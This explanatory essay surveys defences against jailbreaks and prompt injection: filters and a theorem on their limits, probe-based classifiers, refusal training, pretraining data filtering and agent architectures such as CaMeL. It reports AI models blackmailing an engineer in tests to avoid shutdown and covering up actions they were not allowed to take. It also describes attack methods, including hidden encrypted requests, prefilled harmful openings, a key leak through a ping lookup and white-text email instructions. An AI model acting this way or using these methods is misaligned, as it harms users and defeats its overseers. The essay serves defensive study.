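More than 500 people also took part in an online contest for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent work but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They eventually won all 40 challenges. Nasr and colleagues also compared people with an automated search on a smaller set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

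These percentages overstate what an ordinary criminal could do. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, to find out whether a defence could be relied on at all. When they attacked the filters, their program also received the filter's score after each try, which a stranger emailing an assistant would not. But anyone can download three of the four filters and practise on their own copy. Readers can't rank the defences from these results, because the team tested them on different tasks. The experiment does show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is hardly any evidence that a defence is safe.

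### A theorem about filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that no good filter exists for some models, so building a better filter cannot always prevent these failures. Shafi Goldwasser, a member of the team, had also worked on the proof about undetectable backdoors.

In the main theorem, a filter reads each prompt before the model does and must run much faster than the model. This condition is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and a company that trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Ball and colleagues showed that, for at least one model, harmful prompts can be written so that no fast filter can tell them from ordinary ones.

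The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them. Cryptographers widely believe in them but have not proved that they exist. The puzzle in this proof starts with a number *n*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and another number *r*. The solver squares *r*, squares the result, and so on *t* times, always keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The answer is

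*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Each squaring depends on the previous result, so extra computers don't help. But the person who made the puzzle knows *p* and *q*, and can replace the enormous exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Take *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, so that *n* = 55, and let *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Ten squarings give 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, keeps the remainder 24, and calculates that 2^24 also leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small, but in a real puzzle the solver might need billions of squarings and the maker only a few thousand steps.

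The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. After some further mathematical work, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The attacker then hides this string in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes text often chooses at random between words that fit equally well, such as "Hi" and "Hello". The attacker's program uses the next hidden digit to choose instead. Since the digits look random, the finished prompt looks just like one the ordinary program would write.

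The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter would also have to solve the puzzle, but it must return a result long before it could finish.

Nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to behave like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived. The theorem shows that *some* model defeats every fast filter, but not whether GPT-6.2 Astra or any other actual model does. It matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the developer, because a dishonest developer could build such a model on purpose. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million by exploiting what had once looked like a merely theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but many theoretical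 weaknesses never lead to an attack.

In a milder version of the gap between filter and model, an attacker might talk to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions this possibility.

The theorem covers only filters that can't use the model's parameters or internal activity, and a company that runs its own model can build a filter that does. Once the contrived model in the proof has decrypted a harmful request, the request must be present in some form in the model's internal activity, where a monitor might detect it. Ball and colleagues would largely agree with this approach, since they conclude that nobody can separate a system's judgement about harm from its intelligence. The company can also argue that it only needs a filter that makes attacks slow and expensive, even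 if some succeed.

A related theorem shows that any model has a malicious counterpart whose harmful answers a filter can't tell apart from the original's safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. However, the harm in this proof depends on a hidden message that the filter can't decode in time. Instructions for making a weapon are different, because an expert can usually recognise them by reading them.

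### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

Anthropic built a system like this, called Constitutional Classifiers, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, from which the company generates training examples. An earlier version checked prompts and answers separately, and testers got past it with requests and answers that looked harmless on their own. These tricks also made the model's answers less accurate. When Anthropic tested two of them on a set of hard science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and the other lowered it to 49%.

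Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement, which has two stages. While the model writes an answer, a probe reads its internal activity. The probe is very simple. It multiplies each internal number *aᵢ* by a learned weight *wᵢ*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The system averages the probe's score over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't stop an answer. If the average is high, a second classifier scores the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

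Training the probe was difficult because each of Anthropic's examples has one label for the whole conversation, and a conversation that ends with a weapon recipe may start with ordinary chemistry. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely harmful, so a low score on the harmless beginning didn't count as a mistake.

The probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation.

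Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. After 30 hours, one tester found a serious weakness, a method that worked on more than five of the questions.

This is much stronger evidence than a score on old attacks, but it doesn't show precisely how much the system improved. Testers of the earlier version had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The hired testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak against an intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe. Experts outside the bounty programme then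 found several, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Automated tools soon became a bigger problem. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, presented an automated attack that got past the strongest safeguards in commercial use, including classifiers that had survived thousands of hours of human testing. The attack didn't need access to the classifier's parameters or scores. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a May test of the attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks got past the exchange classifier that Anthropic had deployed, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Older tricks had made the model much worse at science, a side benefit of the classifier that this attack removed.

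A search like this probably produces many blocked requests before one works, so a company that monitors each customer's requests over time could notice the pattern and close the account. A filter that checks single exchanges can't detect such a pattern. Monitoring is less effective against an attacker who spreads the requests over many accounts.

Reading internal activity helps because detectors work better together when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same attack only once in 10,000 attempts, but the second adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with those of a text-reading classifier than two text-reading classifiers agreed with each other, even though all had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with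 a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. An attacker who targets both detectors at once can still undo some of this benefit, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017 with image classifiers and their detectors.

The probe is still a learned component, so in principle an attacker can search for prompts that produce a harmful answer while the model's internal activity resembles harmless work. Ball's theorem doesn't apply to a filter with access to the model's internals, but that access doesn't guarantee that the filter will work. Only some companies have this access. A company that builds an email assistant on a rented model sees only the model's text, so it has to rely on the model developer's probes or use the outside filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

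### How much time the filters buy

AISI has tested the safeguards of many leading systems, usually in cooperation with the developers, and has found a universal jailbreak in every one. It also compared how hard it was to get help with biological weapons from two systems released six months apart. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the newer one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. AISI credits such improvements to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers.

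The comparison covers only two systems and one heavily defended subject, so it doesn't establish a trend for the whole industry. Some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and protection was often much weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and AISI thought the effort a company put into its defences mattered most.

Later figures also show that protection varies widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend on automated attempts to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and one that worked for cyberattacks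 cost $24. These figures assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI expected experts to do better.

Strong filters against weapons information achieve less when other models have weak ones, because an attacker refused by one model can move to another. Open-weight models make this worse, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the filters. AISI still argues that delay has value. If the most capable models are hard to misuse for a year, governments and companies can use that time to prepare before cheaper models catch up. By contrast, a better filter against prompt injection protects an assistant's users even if every rival product is easy to attack, because a thief who wants one company's invoices has to fool the assistant that company uses.

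Filters are less suited to that job. AISI notes that a subject is easier to guard when it has few legitimate uses, because the filter can be strict without blocking much ordinary work. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but forwarding an invoice is ordinary office work.

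## Safety training after pretraining, and whether earlier is better

Refusal training also comes late, nearly always after pretraining. Unlike a filter, it changes the model itself, so it could in principle remove a weakness that a filter only covers.

### What refusal training changes

A pretrained model continues text. If someone asks it how to break into a house, it may continue with instructions, more questions or a forum argument, because its training data contained all of these. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two steps. First, they fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which show an assistant politely refusing. Then the model writes its own answers, people or another model score them, and the developers adjust its parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

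*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open-weight assistants, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with the pretrained models they came from. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama 2 assistant began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma assistant began 96.7% with "I am unable".

These openings are enough to prevent most harmful answers. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with the words "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to help, and the models had learned that pattern in pretraining. Refusal training can therefore get good results by teaching a model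 little more than to begin with a refusal.

To check whether this had happened, the researchers looked at each position in a set of harmful answers. At every position a model gives each possible next token *v* a probability. If *p* stands for the assistant's probabilities and *q* for the pretrained model's, the gap between them is

sum over all *v* of *p*(*v*) · log [ *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) ]

The gap is zero where the two models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so training had left the rest of the answer mostly unchanged.

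A model can look very safe in this state. The probability of a harmful answer, with tokens *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, to a request *x* is

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(*h*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁)

Suppose a pretrained model has a 50% chance of starting to help with a harmful request and, once it has started, an 80% chance of finishing. It then gives harmful help 40% of the time. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, the total drops to 0.08%, and a test that makes such requests directly will find almost nothing wrong. But anyone who gets the model past its opening words will still get harmful help 80% of the time.

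Qi and colleagues blamed the training examples, because nobody writes a sample conversation in which an assistant gives half a harmful answer and then stops and refuses. By the scoring step, the model already opens with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful beginning that could receive a low score.

Several known attacks exploit this. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 assistant continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%. The automated search that Zou's group developed in 2023 looks for strings that make a model likely to start its answer with something like "Sure, here is".

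Fine-tuning can undo safety training. After six updates on a small set of harmful examples, Llama 2's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. Teaching Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised its share of harmful answers to 23.4%, though the same fine-tuning barely affected Gemma. A company that fine-tunes an email assistant on its own correspondence might weaken the assistant's refusals without noticing.

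### Making refusals deeper

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, mixed them with ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned Llama 2 again. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer now worked 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and those that supplied 40 tokens worked 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The automatically generated attack strings still worked on 18.4% of requests, about half as often as before. The model became only slightly less useful. This was extra training on a finished model, so safety training after pretraining does not have to be as shallow as it usually is. However, hostile fine-tuning could still remove the protection.

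To address that problem, they tried limiting how far fine-tuning could move the probabilities of the first five tokens. With this limit, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it, and the model still learned to summarise almost as well. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose the limit, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

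*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead made use of the shallowness. Its model starts each reply with a short assessment of what the user wants, followed by a decision to comply or refuse. Training rewards the correct decision, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. The method mainly targets attackers who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. On five collections of such attacks, it raised a Llama 3.1 model's average share of safe answers from 59.9% to 90.4%.

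It reached only 58.5% on the hardest collection, which people had written. The model also refused more harmless requests, rising from 10.0% to 20.4% in one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% in another. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. Those tests use requests that sound dangerous, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal, but refusing more than half of the requests in one test seems like a lot to me. Since the reply depends on the decision, a person running a downloaded copy could presumably write the decision in the model's place.

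### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep it out by removing documents before pretraining. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to compare the effects of filtered and unfiltered data.

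The filter started with a list of technical terms from biology papers. The strictest version removed any document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and kept many of them, reducing the share removed there to 4.96%. Using the classifier added less than 1% to the computation. Even the milder version discarded a lot of harmless biology, because the team preferred removing too much to removing too little.

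The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

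Filtering lowered the scores substantially, and the filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without visible answer options. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same work, is slightly more cautious, saying the models kept "most of the performance" of the unfiltered model.

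Before any tampering, filtering performed about as well as the best late-added method, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no special connection to biology, made circuit breaking ineffective but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The filtered models also resisted hostile fine-tuning on specialised text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. In previous work, protections added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and many within a few dozen.

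That large difference is the best direct evidence that a protection in the training data can outlast one added afterwards. The protection is less impressive in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the makers of the biology test and its accompanying documents had spent over $200,000 on them. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's press release (2025), saying that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't support a claim that absolute, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks would get more out of the models.

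Filtering also did not stop a model from using information it received later. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages, although a person with the same search tool could too. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the passages, so the early and late protections complemented each other. But no combination stopped an attacker who used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

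The team trained the model on invented documents containing false biology, hoping this would work better than leaving it ignorant. This mostly failed, and the documents often raised the model's scores, perhaps because they familiarised it with the subject.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could use the weakness with supplied text by giving vetted scientists a library that the public model has no access to. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a related 2026 project that confines dual-use knowledge during pretraining to separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. Both approaches require the developer to decide before pretraining which knowledge to keep separate.

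### Biological models relearn quickly

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release these models' parameters, and some have left certain viruses out of the training data as a precaution. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes used this filtering to justify an open release.

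Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the precaution on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the excluded viruses and measured how well it predicted sequences from a related species it had not seen. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, it predicted those sequences about as well as the harmless ones from its original training.

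It did much worse with more distant relatives. In one virus family, 1,000 steps improved its predictions by about 20%, but they were still worse than its predictions for harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

On a more practical task, ranking mutations by their effect, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164. This is still weak, since a perfect ranking would score 1, but it is close to the score of a model trained without filtering out viruses. A simple probe of Evo 2's internal activity also recovered useful predictions without fine-tuning. Evo 2 apparently already had some of the ability that the filtering was meant to remove, presumably because viruses have much in common with the rest of biology.

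A larger test appeared in October 2026, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, particularly those of viruses that infect people, while mostly preserving performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing families then restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 of computing time even for the largest.

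The longest hostile fine-tuning run against the language models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would probably cost about as much to rent as the chips used against the viral sequence model. Computing power is therefore unlikely to explain why one kind of model resisted and the other didn't. Data may explain more of the difference. Viral sequences are available in public scientific databases, already in the form the sequence model needs, whereas nobody publishes a well-organised course in weapon-making. The tests also differ, since predicting a sequence depends on patterns that many viruses share, while answering a question may depend on one particular fact.

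If that is right, a filter keeps working only while the removed material is hard to find and hard to infer from what remains. A developer would have to judge this separately for each subject.

### Varying only the timing

Filtering and later training differ in both the timing and the kind of protection, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of timing. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and started the same safety measures at different points.

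The measures changed the training text. Another model rewrote harmful passages so that they explained the danger, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. In some runs, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text. The models trained only on safe text until the measures began. One group of models never got the measures and trained on safe text throughout.

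| Measures start after | Tokens of safe text only | Tokens with the measures in the mix | Average score on seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| Never | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% |

With ordinary decoding, in which the software picks each token from the few most likely ones, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The 20% and 60% models were also the safest after all the models had gone through standard assistant training, which included refusals. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best.

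The ranking changed with safety-aware decoding, which keeps ten possible continuations at once and drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the warning tag. This works best if the model can reliably identify which text deserves the tag. The model that had seen tags from the start was the safest at all three stages, and its internal activity separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly. But when the researchers ran an automated search for jailbreak strings against this kind of decoding, the models with the 20% and 60% starts resisted the attack best.

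Safe data alone did surprisingly badly, given how well filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results. A fact about virology is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads them won't know it. But a model can be willing to go along with a harmful request without ever having read anything harmful. To refuse, it may first need to have seen such requests and learned what was wrong with them. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that developers should filter out dangerous facts and teach the model what is wrong with dangerous conduct.

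The timing result needs some caution because an earlier start also meant more safety material, as the table shows. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the result. That rules out "more is better", but a moderate amount might work best whenever it is introduced, and this design can't separate the effect of amount from the effect of timing. The models were also small, and the variation reported for the ordinary decoding results comes from sampling answers several times, not from repeating the pretraining.

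Still, the study complicates the advice to add safety "as early as possible". Starting at the first token was best for one way of running the model but often not for the other, so a developer would have to know how the product will generate its answers before choosing when to start. Sam and colleagues suspect that a model needs a basic grasp of language before safety training is effective.

The advice holds up better if it is about making decisions early. In all four groups, someone sorted the harmful text from the safe text before training, and no model was trained on the harmful text in its original form. Even the 60% start required a plan from the beginning. The experiment compares schedules within pretraining. No group was trained on unfiltered text and given safety training only afterwards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether late training alone would have done as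 well.

### Which training carries over

Since no set of examples covers every situation, developers need safety training to carry over to situations unlike the examples.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a failure of this kind. In fictional tests, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. In the tests, the model acted as an agent with tools, and it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

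The researchers first trained on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant always behaved well in scenarios much like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and adding more such examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers got about the same result with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million by using conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations looked much less like the tests, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19%.

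Training a model directly on the test scenarios could make it look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Defences against old jailbreaks have the same problem when an attacker writes new ones.

The researchers also trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through the reinforcement learning that followed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents at the same stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models given different documents about the values they should have could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning.

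But the advice conversations were used in ordinary late fine-tuning, and their effects generalized well. Judging by these experiments, a developer may gain as much from better examples as from earlier ones. The tests also used only scenarios written in advance, with no adaptive attacker.

Anthropic has not found a general solution. Jack Lindsey, who researches the inner workings of models at the company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Such failures may also be getting harder to spot from a model's written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier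 Claude models without writing its reasoning down.

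## Designing a system that stays safe when its model is fooled

Filters and safety training aim to make a model misbehave less often. The third premise of the argument for early protection is that early decisions about architecture and permissions can limit the harm when the model misbehaves anyway. Builders who rely on this premise assume that a stranger's email will eventually fool their assistant, and they design the surrounding software so that a fooled assistant can't do much.

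### The model as an untrusted part

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, recommends treating an agent's model the way an operating system treats a program that may be hostile. A program can request a file, but the operating system decides whether to open it. Similarly, the model could only request actions such as reading a file or sending a message, and software outside the model would decide whether to allow them. The same check would apply whether a bad request came from a hidden instruction, an ordinary mistake, a backdoor or a goal of the model's own.

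The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work for the protection to hold. In the email assistant, these are the operating system, the code that talks to the mail server, the policy (the rules on what the assistant may do) and the reference monitor that applies the policy. The model is outside the trusted computing base, along with most tools and whatever they return. The model can send requests to the trusted parts, so those parts have to withstand a hostile model. They should also be small enough to check, like Anderson's monitor.

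In an agent, the reference monitor sits between the model and its tools. It can consist of several checkpoints, such as one in the mail code and one on the network connection, as long as no request can bypass them. A refused request does no harm, so an assistant could be fooled by hidden instructions every day and still be secure. Refusals are also useful evidence, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal them.

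Least privilege isn't enough on its own, because permission to read the inbox doesn't limit where the assistant sends the contents afterward. Information-flow control adds that limit. The software labels every piece of data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before the agent does anything with consequences.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the two usual kinds of label. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that derives even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If a text *z* draws on two documents *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read it:

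readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, if Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The policy for sending mail can then be short. The assistant may send a message if only trusted text led to the decision to send it, or if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices to the sender. The monitor blocks the message because the instruction is untrusted and the stranger isn't allowed to read the invoices. This check doesn't depend on whether the email looks suspicious, which is what filters misjudge.

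### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies five security principles to eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated against real agents. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, tamper resistance and the "human weak link". Tamper resistance means that nobody can alter the trusted parts, and the "human weak link" means that a design must allow for people who misread a warning or choose the wrong setting. The paper's table marks secure information flow as broken in all eleven cases.

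| Attack | What the fooled agent did | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Put its file system on a public web address | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Sent secret keys to an attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Leaked keys after reading a malicious support ticket | Least privilege |
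| Claude Code | Sent keys out inside a network lookup | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Pasted an attacker's command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details onto an attacker's page | Human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory | Saved an instruction to send later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Rewrote its own settings so that an attacker's commands would run | Tamper resistance |
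| DeepSeek | Produced code that stole the user's login in the browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Printed hidden codes that took over the user's terminal | Complete mediation |

The attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how small the gap can be. The attacker hid instructions in a code file. When a developer had Claude Code work on that file, it followed them, opening another file that held secret keys and then running `ping`, a command that tests whether a computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for the developer's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was exempt because it was considered harmless. When `ping` is given a computer's name, it first looks up that name on the network. The attacker had the agent put the keys into the name, so the lookup sent them to a server the attacker controlled.

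The table is better evidence that the old principles describe the new attacks than that following them would have stopped the attacks. For several of the attacks, nobody yet knows how to build the full defence, according to the paper. The classification also involves judgement, since the written accounts of two cases list more broken principles than the table does. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher's blog, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations, and most of them aim to steal data. That partly explains why the information flow principle is broken in every attack.

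### One email, two designs

Suppose the user asks the assistant to deal with a new email about the boiler. The sender, a stranger, offers to visit on Thursday at ten and asks for confirmation. The email also contains an instruction, written below in white text on a white background, to find the latest invoices and send them to another address.

One design gives the assistant full permission to search, send and delete, and adds a warning in its prompt to ignore instructions in emails. The warning may well stop an instruction this crude. But the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran nearly always got past such warnings, and if the warning fails here, the assistant deletes the invoices. The advantage of this design is that the assistant can still do every task it could do before.

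David C recommends a different rule, taken from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can send mail to the user but can't search the user's inbox or write in the user's name. So when the assistant opens the stranger's email, the software withdraws those functions. The white text may still fool the model into requesting the invoices, but the model has no function for fetching them. The prompt also contains no private mail for the model to leak through an image address, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

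The stranger can still corrupt what the assistant tells the user. The summary might leave out a deadline or give the wrong bank account. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, as the table shows for a few ordinary requests.

| Request | Full permissions and a warning | Privileges drop to the author's |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a stranger's email | Works, but hidden text may set off other actions | Works, but the summary may be false |
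| Confirm the plumber's time | Works, with the same risk | The assistant suggests a reply and the user sends it |
| Answer a sender's question from the user's other emails | Works, and could leak those emails | Fails, because the assistant can't search after reading the question |
| Do the ten jobs in a colleague's email | Works, whoever really wrote the list | Only the jobs the colleague could do without the user's account |

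The rule depends on knowing who wrote the text, but attackers can forge a sender's address, and a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's message. If one prompt contains text by several people, the safe way to apply the rule is to let the assistant do only what all of them are allowed to do, which is close to nothing in a busy inbox.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Dropping privileges costs so much because the same model reads the email and acts on it. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Applied to the plumber, the steps are:

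1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires someone to read untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model that has no tools. That model returns a value, such as a time.
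4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable, with labels for where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the call and the labels on its inputs, and allows or denies it.

The planning model might write this program:

```
emails  = search_inbox("plumber")
time    = ask_reader("When is the visit?", emails, format=Time)
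address = ask_reader("Who should get the reply?", emails, format=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="Confirmed for " + time)
```

The white text about invoices reaches only the reading model. It can't add a line to the program, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the email. It can still make the reading model return the wrong time or the attacker's address. Both values came from a stranger's email, so they are labeled untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the last line. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL's split in a formal language and reaches the same result, with the address keeping its untrusted label after the reading model extracts it. If the planning model had taken the address from the user's contacts instead, the message could go out, and the worst remaining outcome would be a confirmation for the wrong hour.

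CaMeL therefore allows the assistant to read a stranger's email and reply to a known contact in the same task, which the privilege rule ruled out. Its threat model is narrower than the one in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, because CaMeL trusts the user, the planning model and the tools. It wasn't designed for a planning model with a backdoor, although its policies would still check that model's tool calls.

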